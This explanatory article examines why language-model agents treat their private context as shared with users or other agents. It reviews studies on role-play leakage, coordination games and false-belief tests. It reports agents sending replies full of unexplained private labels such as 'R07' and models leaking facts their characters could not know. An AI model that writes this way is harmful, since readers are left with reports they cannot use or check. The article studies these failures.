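# Unshared context and the illusion of transparency in language-model agents

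## What an agent sees, what its counterpart sees, and the error in question

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to predict text, works through a task in many steps. It opens files, runs code, searches, takes notes, and sometimes writes to the person who set the task, another agent, or a later session of itself. Its messages draw on everything it has read and done so far, but the recipient has usually seen only a small part of that. People in this position tend to overestimate how well others can tell what they know, want or intend, a bias psychologists call the illusion of transparency. Language-model agents may make a similar error, writing and acting as though the recipient had seen what they have seen. If they do, the results range from unusable reports to dealings between agents in which each side assumes its own intentions are obvious and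 misreads the other's response.

In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) collected a reply in which a large language model (LLM) agent referred to `crn_hierbm25_L`, a label it had invented during its work. The label looks like the name of an experimental run, and a specialist might guess that the run involved BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results. But the person who had asked for the work had never seen the run, and neither the reply nor the earlier messages explained the name.

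Another reply from the same study shows where such names come from. The requester wanted a small language model to come close to a large one at answering questions about long documents, and asked for a survey of the area and a few directions to try. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, made 41 tool calls, including five searches of a literature index and 22 simulated studies. It then reported that one technique had shown "exactly R07's stated failure mode" and that its own result refined R09. R07 and R09 were the index's numbers for two papers, so a colleague who had watched the agent work would have understood the report.

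The agent may just have kept using the words it had been working with, so the reply alone does not show that it thought its reader knew what R07 was.

### What an agent's context contains

A language model works from what it learned in training and the text it is given, which is called its context. The context window is the most text it can take in at once. An agent's context begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever built the product. It grows with each message, tool call (a search, a command, a request to open a file) and tool output. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and products often hide or shorten this reasoning.

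In the set-up that Jiang and colleagues used, when a job grows too long for the context window, the agent writes a summary that replaces the earlier history. The requester never sees this summary, though it may replace messages that they did see. Each new session opens with documents from the agent's own workspace, which serve as its memory.

| Material in the agent's context | Who else normally sees it |
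|---|---|
| The requester's messages and files, the agent's earlier replies | The requester |
| System prompt | The developer who wrote it, often not the requester |
| Tool calls and their outputs | Nobody, unless the software shows a log and someone reads it |
| Reasoning before a reply | Nobody, or the requester in shortened form |
| Notes and memory files | Later sessions of the agent, and anyone who opens the folder |
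| Summary of earlier history | Nobody |
| Instructions to a sub-agent | The sub-agent |
| A sub-agent's final message | The requester sees only what the agent passes on |

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts. In *Create custom subagents*, Anthropic advises developers to use one when a side job would otherwise fill the main conversation with logs and search results that nobody will need again. The sub-agent works in its own context. According to Anthropic's guide to its software kit for building agents, the parent agent passes on only one piece of text, the prompt, and Anthropic tells developers to include any file paths, error messages or decisions that the sub-agent will need. In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic states that the sub-agent does not receive the parent's conversation history, tool results or system prompt. The exception is a fork, a sub-agent that starts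 with a copy of the conversation so far.

The sub-agent returns only its final message to the parent, which doesn't see its searches or dead ends. The parent may condense that message again before passing it on, in which case the user reads a summary of a summary. Sub-agents can now start their own sub-agents, which the earlier version of the guide ruled out, so the chain can be longer. This is how one company's system works, and other developers may divide the information differently.

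The separation between agents from different companies is deliberate. In April 2025, Google published the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, as a common format for passing tasks between such agents. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents cooperate based on the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, and need not share their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations. Version 1.0, final since March 2026, keeps this principle. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains to developers that the client gets a card describing the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Companies have obvious reasons not to open their agents' memory to outsiders. The principle also allows an agent to explain itself, but the sender has to work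 out what the recipient is missing.

### Private context, shared record and over-attribution

An agent's private context is everything it has received or produced that its counterpart has not seen, such as tool outputs, notes, memory and hidden reasoning. The shared record is what both have seen, which consists of the messages they have exchanged and the files open to both. If *A* is everything the agent has received or produced, and *B* is the same for its counterpart, then the private context is *A* \ *B* and the shared record is *A* ∩ *B*. Over-attribution is the error of treating something in the agent's private context as known to the counterpart.

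Context is private only in relation to a particular person or agent. The prompt that an agent writes for its sub-agent is part of the record those two share, but it is private from the user. Two agents can also have the same information without knowing that they share it, as when both have opened the same file and neither knows that the other did.

The comparison with people draws on two related biases, the illusion of transparency and the curse of knowledge. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998), in *The Illusion of Transparency*, found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that people who feel disgust think it shows more than it does. They suggest that people start from their own experience and adjust too little when they imagine someone else's view. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging or addressing someone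 who knows less. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, found it even where ignoring the extra information would have paid. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003), in *The Illusion of Transparency in Negotiations*, measured the illusion in bargaining. Twenty-four students negotiated in pairs over which of two campuses would employ each of eight psychologists, and tried to hide how much each psychologist was worth to them. Afterwards they put the chance that their partner could name their most valuable psychologist at 72 percent, and their least valuable at 76 percent. The partners were right 58 and 63 percent of the time, compared with one time in eight for a blind guess. The sample was small, but in a second study, with 240 business students, negotiators who were trying to communicate their preferences also overestimated how many others had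 understood them. Those negotiators were in a position closer to that of an agent writing a report. A third study used onlookers who knew a negotiator's preferences but had not negotiated, and Van Boven and colleagues concluded from it that the curse of knowledge alone does not explain the result. Their explanation is that negotiators feel their preferences leaking out. Over-attribution, as defined above, does not require an agent to have any such feeling.

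### Four look-alikes, and a harder case

Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, groups both biases as common-ground overestimation and illustrates it with a stylised hospital handover. A clinician tells a colleague that a patient has "some abdominal discomfort". The clinician has in mind moderate pain and a low red blood cell count, which together suggest internal bleeding. The colleague takes the remark to mean routine discomfort after an operation. In Abbaschian's account, the clinician assumed that the colleague already had the wider picture. In a slightly different case, the clinician could have used the same words for a quite different reason.

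Suppose the clinician overlooked the blood result that morning and now leaves it out because they would rather not discuss it. This is deliberate withholding, and it depends on an accurate view of what the colleague does not know. An agent bargaining for a buyer also withholds information deliberately, and legitimately, when it does not reveal the most the buyer would pay.

The clinician may also have left out the blood count because the handover form has room for only one line. Agents are often instructed to be concise too, so a report that mentions two of 22 studies is weak evidence of what its writer assumed the reader knew.

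The clinician may also fail to ask. Perhaps the colleague has read the surgeon's notes and knows that the patient takes a blood thinner, but the clinician doesn't realize that the colleague knows something the clinician doesn't. This is a mistake about the colleague's private context, not the clinician's own. When two agents share a task, each has to tell and ask, and their failure alone does not show whether the telling or the asking went wrong.

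Finally, a clinician might read out the whole chart, including information the colleague is not entitled to know. This looks, if anything, like the reverse of over-attribution, because a speaker who thought the colleague already knew the information would have had less reason to say it. An agent that believes a secret is already out may also see no harm in mentioning it, but the disclosure alone is no evidence that the agent believed this.

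Someone who knows what the other person can see but does not use that knowledge is harder to classify. In the director task, which Abbaschian discusses, a participant moves objects among slots on another person's instructions, and some slots are visible only to the participant. The instructor asks for the tape, meaning a cassette tape that both can see. Participants tended to look first at a roll of adhesive tape in a slot hidden from the instructor, and a substantial proportion reached for it. They had an accurate picture of what the instructor could see, so Abbaschian counts this as a failure of perspective-taking, not as common-ground overestimation. An agent might likewise answer correctly, when asked, that the user has never opened the literature index, and still write "R07" in its next message. The message would look the same as one caused by over-attribution. The remedy would probably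 differ, since telling the agent what its reader has seen can correct a mistaken belief but adds nothing if the agent already had it right.

### Three grades of evidence

Because one message can have many causes, studies of agents differ in how much they can establish. The weakest evidence is a message that lacks what its reader needs. It may contain an information gap, an expression that the reader cannot interpret from the message and the shared record, such as "R07". Or it may omit a fact that the reader's next step depends on. Such messages matter in practice because the reader is stuck whatever the cause. But brevity, withholding, unused knowledge and habit could explain them about as well as over-attribution could.

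An agent gives stronger evidence of the error when it says or reasons that the other side already knows. If it writes in its reasoning that the user has seen the results table and needs no reminder, but the user has not seen it, then withholding is no longer a plausible explanation for the omission, and brevity is at most a partial one. The negotiation experiments provided unusually exact evidence of this kind, because the students stated a percentage that the experimenters could compare with what the students' partners actually knew. An experimenter can ask an agent the same question. However, a model's written reasoning or its answer to a direct question may not reflect what governs its messages, and a phrase like "as you know" may be just a manner of speaking.

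The most demanding test changes only what the counterpart can see. The agent has the same task and findings in both versions, but in one it learns that the reader has the results file open, and in the other that the reader has never seen it. The experimenter then compares *P*(*m* | *A*, *s*) with *P*(*m* | *A*, *u*), where *m* is the message, *A* is the rest of the agent's context, and *s* and *u* stand for a reader who has or has not seen the file. An agent that takes account of the reader will explain more in the *u* version. If the two distributions are the same, the reader's access made no difference to what the agent wrote.

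The agent must have received clear information about what its reader can access; otherwise, an unchanged message shows only that the agent lacked that information. The message must also omit something the uninformed reader needs, because an agent that explains everything to everyone would also write the same text both times. Even when both conditions are met, the comparison cannot distinguish an agent that wrongly believes its reader is informed from one that knows what the reader lacks and ignores it. To tell these apart, the experimenter must also ask the agent, in the same setting, what it thinks the reader knows.

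## Why a language model might treat its own context as shared

An agent may write "R07" to someone who has never opened the index because of how language models process text, the conversations they learned from, or training that rewarded answering over asking. If the recipient is a copy of the same model, the agent may also expect the copy to think as it does. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors. Researchers have tested some of these explanations more than others, mostly on tasks other than writing a report.

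### One stream of text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The user's question, a search result and a private note all enter this calculation in the same form, as tokens. The model has no separate record of who has seen which passage. The only clues are in the text itself, such as a header that labels a message as the user's or the assistant's, or perhaps a sentence explaining that the user can't see tool outputs.

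If over-attribution comes from this, private material should slip into messages even when the model can correctly say who has seen it. The layout of the context should matter a lot, and removing the material should end the problem. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found all three in role-play. The model spoke as a character, and its input included speech that the character could not hear or understand, along with data about what the character could perceive. Each of the 480 scenes had a second version with a different hidden fact, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight (downloadable) models, characters used what was said in a language they did not know 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and used what was said out of earshot 72 points more often.

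Ten of the 11 models correctly identified, in at least 87 percent of scenes, whether the character could understand the foreign speech, but they leaked just as much in the scenes they judged correctly. In one comparison, changing only the layout of the scene data raised the leak for Google's Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points. When Zhang replaced each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, the average leak fell to zero.

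But five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked, and they presumably also work through a single stream of text. The architecture may make the error easy, but training can evidently prevent much of it. Zhang's task also differs from an agent's. It tests whether a model gives a character knowledge of speech the character didn't hear. A model might avoid that error and still write "R07" to a reader who doesn't know what it means.

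Even telling a model to disregard something may not remove its influence. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for yes-or-no decisions about people, with and without stating their race and gender. The two sets of answers differed by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. When the researchers asked the model to answer as if it did not know these details, the difference grew to 9.24.

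Message headers affect how some models represent text internally. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal representations distinguished the assistant's message from the others, and seven of these models could also identify it as their own. Qwen3.8-27B has this distinction, but two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture do not, which again suggests that it comes from training. However, a representation of who wrote a text doesn't show who has read it, which is what matters for over-attribution. An agent writes both its reply to the user and its note to itself, but the user sees only the reply.

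### Do models keep track of other people's beliefs?

Researchers have looked for such beliefs with probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment on two small models that read stories about characters with false beliefs. The probes could separately recover what the protagonist believed and what an all-knowing reader would know. When the researchers steered the models' activity along the directions the probes had found, the models' answers changed, so the models were probably using this information. However, the representation of the protagonist's belief shifted with irrelevant changes in wording, while that of the all-knowing reader's view stayed fairly stable.

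*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that models that process images and video also encode both perspectives. For text, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that the model binds each character to an object and its state, then looks back to that binding when asked a question. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in strategic games, models' internal beliefs are more accurate than the ones they state.

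This makes it unlikely that models have no representation of what others know. They may have one but fail to use it when they write. However, these experiments concern characters in stories and opponents in games, not an agent's readers. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, also warn that a model can match people's answers about beliefs without using the computation that people use, so success on such a test may not carry over to writing a report.

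Vision-language models show a loosely similar bias. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 103 models on how a string of characters looks from another position, and about 76 percent of all answers gave the camera's view. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (2026) found that describing the other viewpoint in words helped, but special tokens for it helped more. A dedicated marker for "the user has not seen this" might also work better than a sentence. The comparison is limited because the visual task requires mental rotation.

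### Conversations that everyone can see

In an ordinary chat, both parties have seen nearly every line. A model that learned from such chats could assume that the other party knows everything in its context and almost always be right. The same assumption would mislead an agent, because most of its context is private. If this is the cause, training on conversations in which each side has private information should reduce the error, while training on more dialogue in which both sides see everything should not.

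*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence. The researchers gave pairs of fictional characters private goals, such as buying a chair for $80 when the seller was asking $100. In one condition, a single model received both goals and wrote the whole conversation. In another, two agents took turns, and each received only its own character's goal. A third condition also used two agents but gave each the other's information. The researchers ran 450 conversations per condition with each of GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, and another model scored how far the characters achieved their goals.

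The single writer did better than the agents with private goals. In the task of finding a mutual friend, the agents did as well as the single writer once they could see each other's information, so the missing information does seem to have caused the difficulty. Sharing information did not have this effect in bargaining, where the single writer always had the characters reach a deal, whereas separate agents tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely. Some of the single writer's apparent success in bargaining therefore came from controlling both sides.

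Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations written by a single all-knowing model, which brought only limited improvement when the fine-tuned model had to act as a separate agent. That fits the explanation, but both models are now old, and the decisive comparison would also need a model trained on conversations between agents with private information.

Zhang suggests that fiction may teach a similar habit, because a narrator often translates foreign speech for the reader or reports what a character failed to notice. When models wrote a character's line as the scene's author, they leaked 76 and 81 points for the two kinds of speech, compared with 82 and 87 when they played the character. So the models may have been writing as an all-knowing narrator even in role-play. But a model that cannot keep its context from influencing its words would also leak under both instructions.

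### Training that rewards an answer over a question

A clarifying question can expose a mistaken assumption before it does damage, but training may discourage models from asking. Developers usually train a chat model first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to produce the kind of answer that raters preferred (preference optimization). A rater comparing two single replies may well prefer the one that gets on with the task. If so, we would expect models to check their assumptions less after preference optimization, and more when the reward encourages checking.

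Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had models write the next message of a teacher, persuader or emotional supporter in conversations between people. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements, which they call grounding acts because they help people establish what they both understand. The models' messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the human ones to contain such an act. Supervised fine-tuning of the open model Mistral 7B did not measurably change how well its grounding acts matched people's, and the match worsened as preference optimization went on. This may be because 13.77 percent of the preferred answers in the preference data contained a question, compared with 18.35 percent of the rejected ones.

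The Mistral result is easy to overstate. After preference optimization, the model's agreement with people about when to use clarifying questions and acknowledgements declined. But clarifying questions made up less than 1 percent of its messages both before and after, and acknowledgements became more common.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that users in real chat logs clarified in 6 percent of their turns and models in 2 percent. But human assistants in a comparison dataset also clarified in only 2 percent, though their tasks were different. Models differed more clearly from human assistants in follow-up questions. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did, while the ratio in the conversations between people was 1.7.

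*Let Me Clarify* (2026) reported that clarifying questions were still rare in practice, but newer experiments suggest that the training method and the reward matter a lot. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on a task that sometimes required several questions to identify what a speaker meant. In one run, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after one question in 84 percent of the cases that needed two or three. Another method avoided this decline. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), rewarding useful clarification of unanswerable questions improved both clarification and the accuracy of ordinary answers.

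Training can also change how well models keep track of what others believe. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that post-training improved performance on false-belief tests overall, but that training for reasoning made performance worse when the story only implied what a character knew.

Asking too few questions would better explain why an agent's mistaken assumption persists than why it arises. An agent that knows its reader has never seen the index can explain what R07 is without asking anything.

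### Copies of the same model

Agents in a team are often copies of one model. Copies share what they learned in training, but not what each has read during the current job. An agent may still rely on egocentric projection, choosing as if the other agent had the same associations or information as itself. Because a copy often does have the same associations, the agent might become too confident that it also has the same information. If so, the agent would probably explain less to a copy than to a person or a different model that had seen the same material as the copy.

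The most direct sign that models treat their own context as shared comes from Christian and Mazor, who gave models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. Sometimes the model sent the facts of a case but left out the question. Christian and Mazor conclude that it assumed the copy could see the conversation. They do not report how often this happened, and they did not test whether models make the same omission when writing to a different model, so carelessness explains the result just as well.

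*Looking Inward* (2024) proposes that models predict their own behavior by simulating it, though its evidence covers only simple tasks. A model with this ability might predict a copy's behavior the same way, without accounting for the copy's different context. Similarity between models does not seem to guarantee good communication. In the block-building experiments in *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini had no consistent advantage when a copy of itself gave the instructions instead of the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

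### Why the writer may not notice what is missing

VanderHoeven and colleagues also give a formal account of when an instruction is fully actionable, for agents that share a goal but hold different information. It uses these symbols:

- Φ is the set of elementary propositions relevant to the task, such as "a red block belongs in this corner".
- *d*ᵢ is the information held by the speaker, agent *i*, and φ(*d*ᵢ) is the set of propositions in Φ that follow from it. Some of them may already be public, so this is broader than private context.
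- *w*ₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, which all the agents can see, and φ(*w*ₜ) is the set of propositions true in it.
- *u* is the instruction, and φ(*u*) is the set of propositions it conveys.

For the instruction to be fully actionable, every proposition in φ(*u*) must belong to φ(*d*ᵢ), and at least one must lie outside φ(*w*ₜ). In other words, what the speaker says must be true to its information and must add something to the public state. The recoverability ratio must also equal 1:

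|φ(*u*) ∩ φ(*d*ᵢ)| / |φ(*u*) ∪ (φ(*d*ᵢ) \ φ(*w*ₜ))| = 1

The vertical bars denote the number of propositions in a set. The numerator counts the propositions the speaker states that match its information. The denominator counts everything it states, plus everything it holds that is not yet public. The ratio falls if the speaker leaves out a relevant fact or adds an unsupported claim. VanderHoeven and colleagues prove that an instruction meets these conditions only if it follows the four maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice: be truthful, be relevant, say neither too much nor too little, and be clear.

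Suppose the speaker holds five facts, *p*₁ to *p*₅. Only *p*₁ is public, and the speaker states *p*₂ and *p*₃. Both are true and new, but *p*₄ and *p*₅ are missing, so the ratio is 2/4. The theorem takes the public state as given. Applying it to over-attribution, where the speaker gets that state wrong, is a step taken here and not in the paper. If the speaker wrongly counts *p*₄ and *p*₅ as public, the calculation comes out differently:

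| | Actual public state | Public state as the speaker counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | *p*₁ | *p*₁, *p*₄, *p*₅ |
| Facts still to convey | *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄, *p*₅ | *p*₂, *p*₃ |
| Facts stated | *p*₂, *p*₃ | *p*₂, *p*₃ |
| Recoverability ratio | 2/4 | 2/2 |

If the speaker states *n* new facts and omits *e* others because it wrongly counts them as public, the true ratio of stated to total new facts is *n*/(*n* + *e*), but the speaker always calculates 1 and so sees nothing missing. Rereading the message will not help, however large *e* becomes, unless the speaker also rechecks what the listener has seen. A question from the listener about an omitted fact, such as *p*₄, could reveal the mistake.

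The formula requires every relevant fact the speaker holds, so a deliberately brief message also gets a low ratio. The ratio depends heavily on which propositions are included in Φ.

In their full proof, VanderHoeven and colleagues also subtract facts that the speaker stated in earlier turns. This avoids repetition but introduces another possible error. An agent that counts writing *p*₄ in its notes as telling the user will drop *p*₄ from the facts it still has to convey. Even a fact that the agent did send may not be shared yet. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) draws on the theory that a contribution joins the common ground only after both sides have enough evidence that they understand and accept it.

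## Tests of whether models separate their own knowledge from another's

A speaker who wrongly assumes the listener knows a fact will leave it out without noticing the mistake. To test models for this mistake, experimenters need a task in which they know exactly what each side has seen and the mistake changes the outcome. Psychologists have long used such tasks to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. In 2026 several researchers adapted them for language models, and their results look contradictory. Most models in one game chose as if their partner shared their private information, but OpenAI's GPT-5 showed no bias on a well-known test of the curse of knowledge.

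### Choosing the same word without talking

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) have two copies of a model play a word-matching game. Each copy receives a profession and the same four words, in random order. The players cannot communicate, and they win if they pick the same word. In one game, a bespoke tailor and a general surgeon choose among *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*. They have to find a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough that each player expects the other to choose it. Which word stands out depends on what the players know about each other, which the prompts state outright.

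| Version | What the tailor knows | What the surgeon knows | Expected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | The partner is a surgeon, who knows it is playing with a tailor | The partner is a tailor, who knows it is playing with a surgeon | *stitches* |
| Asymmetric | The partner is a surgeon, who does not know the tailor's profession | Nothing about the partner's profession, except that the partner knows the surgeon's | *scalpel* |
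| Zero knowledge | Nothing about the partner, who knows nothing about the tailor | Nothing about the partner, who knows nothing about the surgeon | *bicycle* |

When both players know each other's professions, *stitches* suits both trades, so neither has to guess whether to choose the surgeon's word or the tailor's. In the asymmetric version, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so it should pick *scalpel* and trust its better-informed partner to do the same. The tailor therefore has to give up both *fabric* and *stitches*. With zero knowledge, neither player can count on the other to think of its trade, so both should pick *bicycle*, the only word unrelated to either trade.

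For the tailor, the symmetric and asymmetric versions differ only in what the surgeon knows, which makes this the demanding comparison described at the start. A tailor that picks *stitches* in both versions acts as if the surgeon knew about the tailoring. The surgeon's part in the asymmetric version is much easier, because the first word its profession brings to mind is the right one.

Rocca and colleagues wrote 10 scenarios of this kind with the help of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran each in three versions with three prompts on 14 models, for a total of 1,260 games. Most of the models were open-weight ones with 1 to 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched on the expected word almost every time in the symmetric and asymmetric versions. Most other models did so in only about 20 to 30 percent of asymmetric games, which is still better than chance, since two players choosing at random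 would both choose *scalpel* one time in 16. The failures came mostly from the informed player, who chose its own word or the shared one.

The zero-knowledge version was the hardest. With ordinary prompts, most models almost never reached the expected word, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did poorly. In nearly all the failures, at least one player had chosen the word for its own profession. This is a simple form of egocentric projection, in which the tailor chooses *fabric* because its prompt says it is a tailor, even though its partner has never seen that prompt.

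One of the three prompts asked only for a word, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third told the model to consider what each player knew about the other. The third prompt raised most models to between 10 and 30 percent in the zero-knowledge version, and it also helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. Elsewhere the effects were uneven. Asking for reasoning tended to reduce accidental matches on some other word, but it led to reliable success only in the most capable models. Weaker models often reasoned about their partner from facts that contradicted the prompt.

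In failed asymmetric games, the most common errors in the models' reasoning were ignoring or misstating what the other player knew. Models seldom got their own knowledge wrong. These errors are better evidence of a mistaken belief than word choice alone. But in many games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly and still failed to coordinate.

Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled these errors, and Rocca and colleagues have not yet measured how well its labels agree with human ones. Gemini also wrote the scenarios and scored best, so the word lists may suit its associations. The test used only ten scenarios, and each model played only with a copy of itself.

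The lack of human players matters most in the zero-knowledge version, because nobody has checked that two people would settle on *bicycle*. A tailor who sees *scalpel* on the list could guess that the partner is a surgeon and choose *stitches*, a clever choice that would count as a failure. Such guesses can't explain many of the failures, though, given how many players simply picked their own word.

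### Speaking for a character who knows less

Zhang's role-play experiment, discussed above, tests the same separation in open-ended dialogue. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks the model's character, who knows no Spanish, what they said. If the character mentions a mirror or the warehouse, the model has either guessed or used a sentence its character could not understand.

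The twin scene, in which the speakers mention a different object and place, corrects for guesses. The score for a reply is

*D* = *I*(target) − *I*(foil)

where *I*(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own scene, *I*(foil) is 1 if it names the one from the twin, and each is otherwise 0. A model that always guesses the warehouse scores 1 in the scene where that is correct and −1 in the twin, an average of 0. If its answer follows the hidden fact in both scenes, it scores 1 each time, which Zhang reports as 100 points of "net use".

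The averages of 67 and 72 points given earlier for the 11 open-weight models come from this score. One character, played by Gemma-4-31B, described words it could not have heard as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". When noise of the same form replaced the speech, only 0.3 percent of replies hit the target. Net use was still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said. Larger models were no less prone to this error. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 14 points in the smallest model to 83 in one about ten times its size.

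Most of these models judged correctly what the character could perceive, and sometimes the contradiction appeared within one reply. One character protested that it couldn't understand a word, then added, "Something about the parking lot, though." The evidence for unheard speech is a little less clear, because two of the 11 models often misread the marker indicating that the character could not hear.

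A second set of scenes added actions the character could not see and private messages it could not read. The private messages are probably the closest match to an agent's situation, since the model has read something that another party has not. Net use there was 72 points. When four of the models chose where a character should search, changing the fact the character could not know also shifted the choice by 49 to 63 points.

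Five proprietary models rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point in the main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached at most 9. These models still passed on what the character *could* perceive in about 99 percent of control replies, so they did not avoid leaks by saying nothing. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reached 26 points when its input only listed the character's languages. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high cut that to 3. Reasoning helped the open-weight models much less. On average it made no difference for foreign speech, and nearly all of the improvement for unheard speech came from one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

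Good behavior could also depend on details that should not matter. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B ignored the limits of a character's hearing in the first set of scenes but mostly respected them in the second. Zhang traced the difference by carrying features of the first format over to the second, one at a time. The layout effect already described for Gemma was even larger on 96 new scenes, where it raised net use from 0 to 96 points. For Qwen, the cause was the character description, which raised net use from 9 to 68 points. Changing the system prompt, character description, layout and question together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at 1 or below.

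Every agent product arranges tool outputs, notes and messages in its own way. If the same sensitivity applies there, a model that keeps track of its reader in one product may fail to in another. (Filtering the input, which stopped the leak in role-play, is harder for an agent, because it needs its private context to do the work.)

Playing a character who knows less also differs from addressing a separate agent, because the role-player has to withhold what it knows, while an agent writing a report usually has to supply it. The companion in the scenes is a listener, but the score depends on what the character knows, not on what the companion knows.

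The leak looks much like the "R07" failure, in which private material appears in a text as though it belonged there. It is much less informative about facts that go missing. The scenes are also short, with one hidden fact each, whereas an agent deep in a long job has hundreds of private facts to sort. The proprietary models were asked only the direct question about what the speakers had said.

### Where will Alice look for her violin?

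Yongsatianchot (2026), in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, repeats an experiment that the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom published in 2007. Four containers stand in a row: blue, purple, red and green. Alice puts her violin in the blue one and goes outside. Her sister Beth moves the violin to the red container, then rearranges the row to red, green, purple and blue. The task is to estimate, in percent, the chance that Alice will look first in each container when she comes back to play.

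Alice saw none of this, so she should look in the blue container. The experiment varies what the respondent knows. In one version, respondents read only that Beth moved the violin to another container. In another, they read that she moved it to the red one, which now stands where the blue one used to be, so Alice might plausibly look there out of habit. In the last, they read that she moved it to the purple one, which stands somewhere else. Alice's belief is the same in all three. If respondents rate Alice as more likely to look in a container merely because they know the violin is there, their own knowledge has affected their prediction.

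Human adults raised their estimate for a container by 11 percentage points when they knew the violin was in it, and by a further 15 points when that container was also a plausible place to look. Their average estimate for the blue container was between 59 and 71 percent. GPT-5 gave it almost exactly 100 percent in every version, at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

Older models failed, but not in the way people do. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container a probability of 12 to 35 percent, and its answers seemed to address where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43 percent when it wasn't told the violin's true location and about 77 percent when it was, which is the reverse of the curse of knowledge. Some of GPT-4o's answers assumed that Alice would return to the container's old position instead of to the blue container.

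The result for GPT-5 is clear, but it comes from one puzzle of a very familiar kind. Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict what people would answer. GPT-5 mentioned research findings in about half of its reasoning on that question, typically the finding that most people choose the original container, so it evidently recognized the kind of test. It also predicted that people would give the blue container 80 to 85 percent, which is less biased than people actually are.

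### Answering correctly and acting otherwise

These experiments may conflict partly because they tested different models. GPT-5 took part in neither the word game nor the role-play, and the strongest models did well in both. But this can't fully explain the conflict, because the open-weight models failed the role-play in scenes where they answered the question about the character correctly.

The story about Alice centers on her mistaken belief, and the reader is asked explicitly what she will do. But the role-player is asked about some mechanics and has to remember, unprompted, that its character speaks no Spanish. Models can correctly answer questions about who knows what and still fail to act or speak accordingly.

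*SimpleToM*, a set of short stories first released in 2024, tests separately whether a model can identify what a character knows and whether it can predict what the character will do. For example, if a shopper picks up a carton of milk that has spoiled but shows no sign of it, a model might correctly say that the shopper doesn't know this, then wrongly predict that the shopper will put the carton back. *SimpleToM* reported that the leading models of the time were much better at the first task than the second. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran the stories on three smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's state of mind in 99.4 percent of cases but correctly predicted the resulting behavior in only 28.9 percent. When the prompt included a reminder of that state of mind, its accuracy in predicting behavior rose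 to 63.2 percent.

The reminder told the model nothing it couldn't already infer, so much of the difficulty lay in using those inferences. On another benchmark, though, Saxena and colleagues found a gap of at most 8.5 points, and on a third, one of the three models did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. The gap is real, but language models don't show it consistently.

*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible reasons for it: the model lacks the ability, has it but does not use it spontaneously, or represents the other's belief without connecting it to the choice of action. The review also suggests that models may use what they know about beliefs only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem, which would fit GPT-5's perfect score on a kind of puzzle it recognized. If so, agents might not use this knowledge in ordinary work, because a request to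 write up last night's test results does not resemble a theory-of-mind problem the way the story about Alice and her violin does.

#### A game of telling, asking and passing

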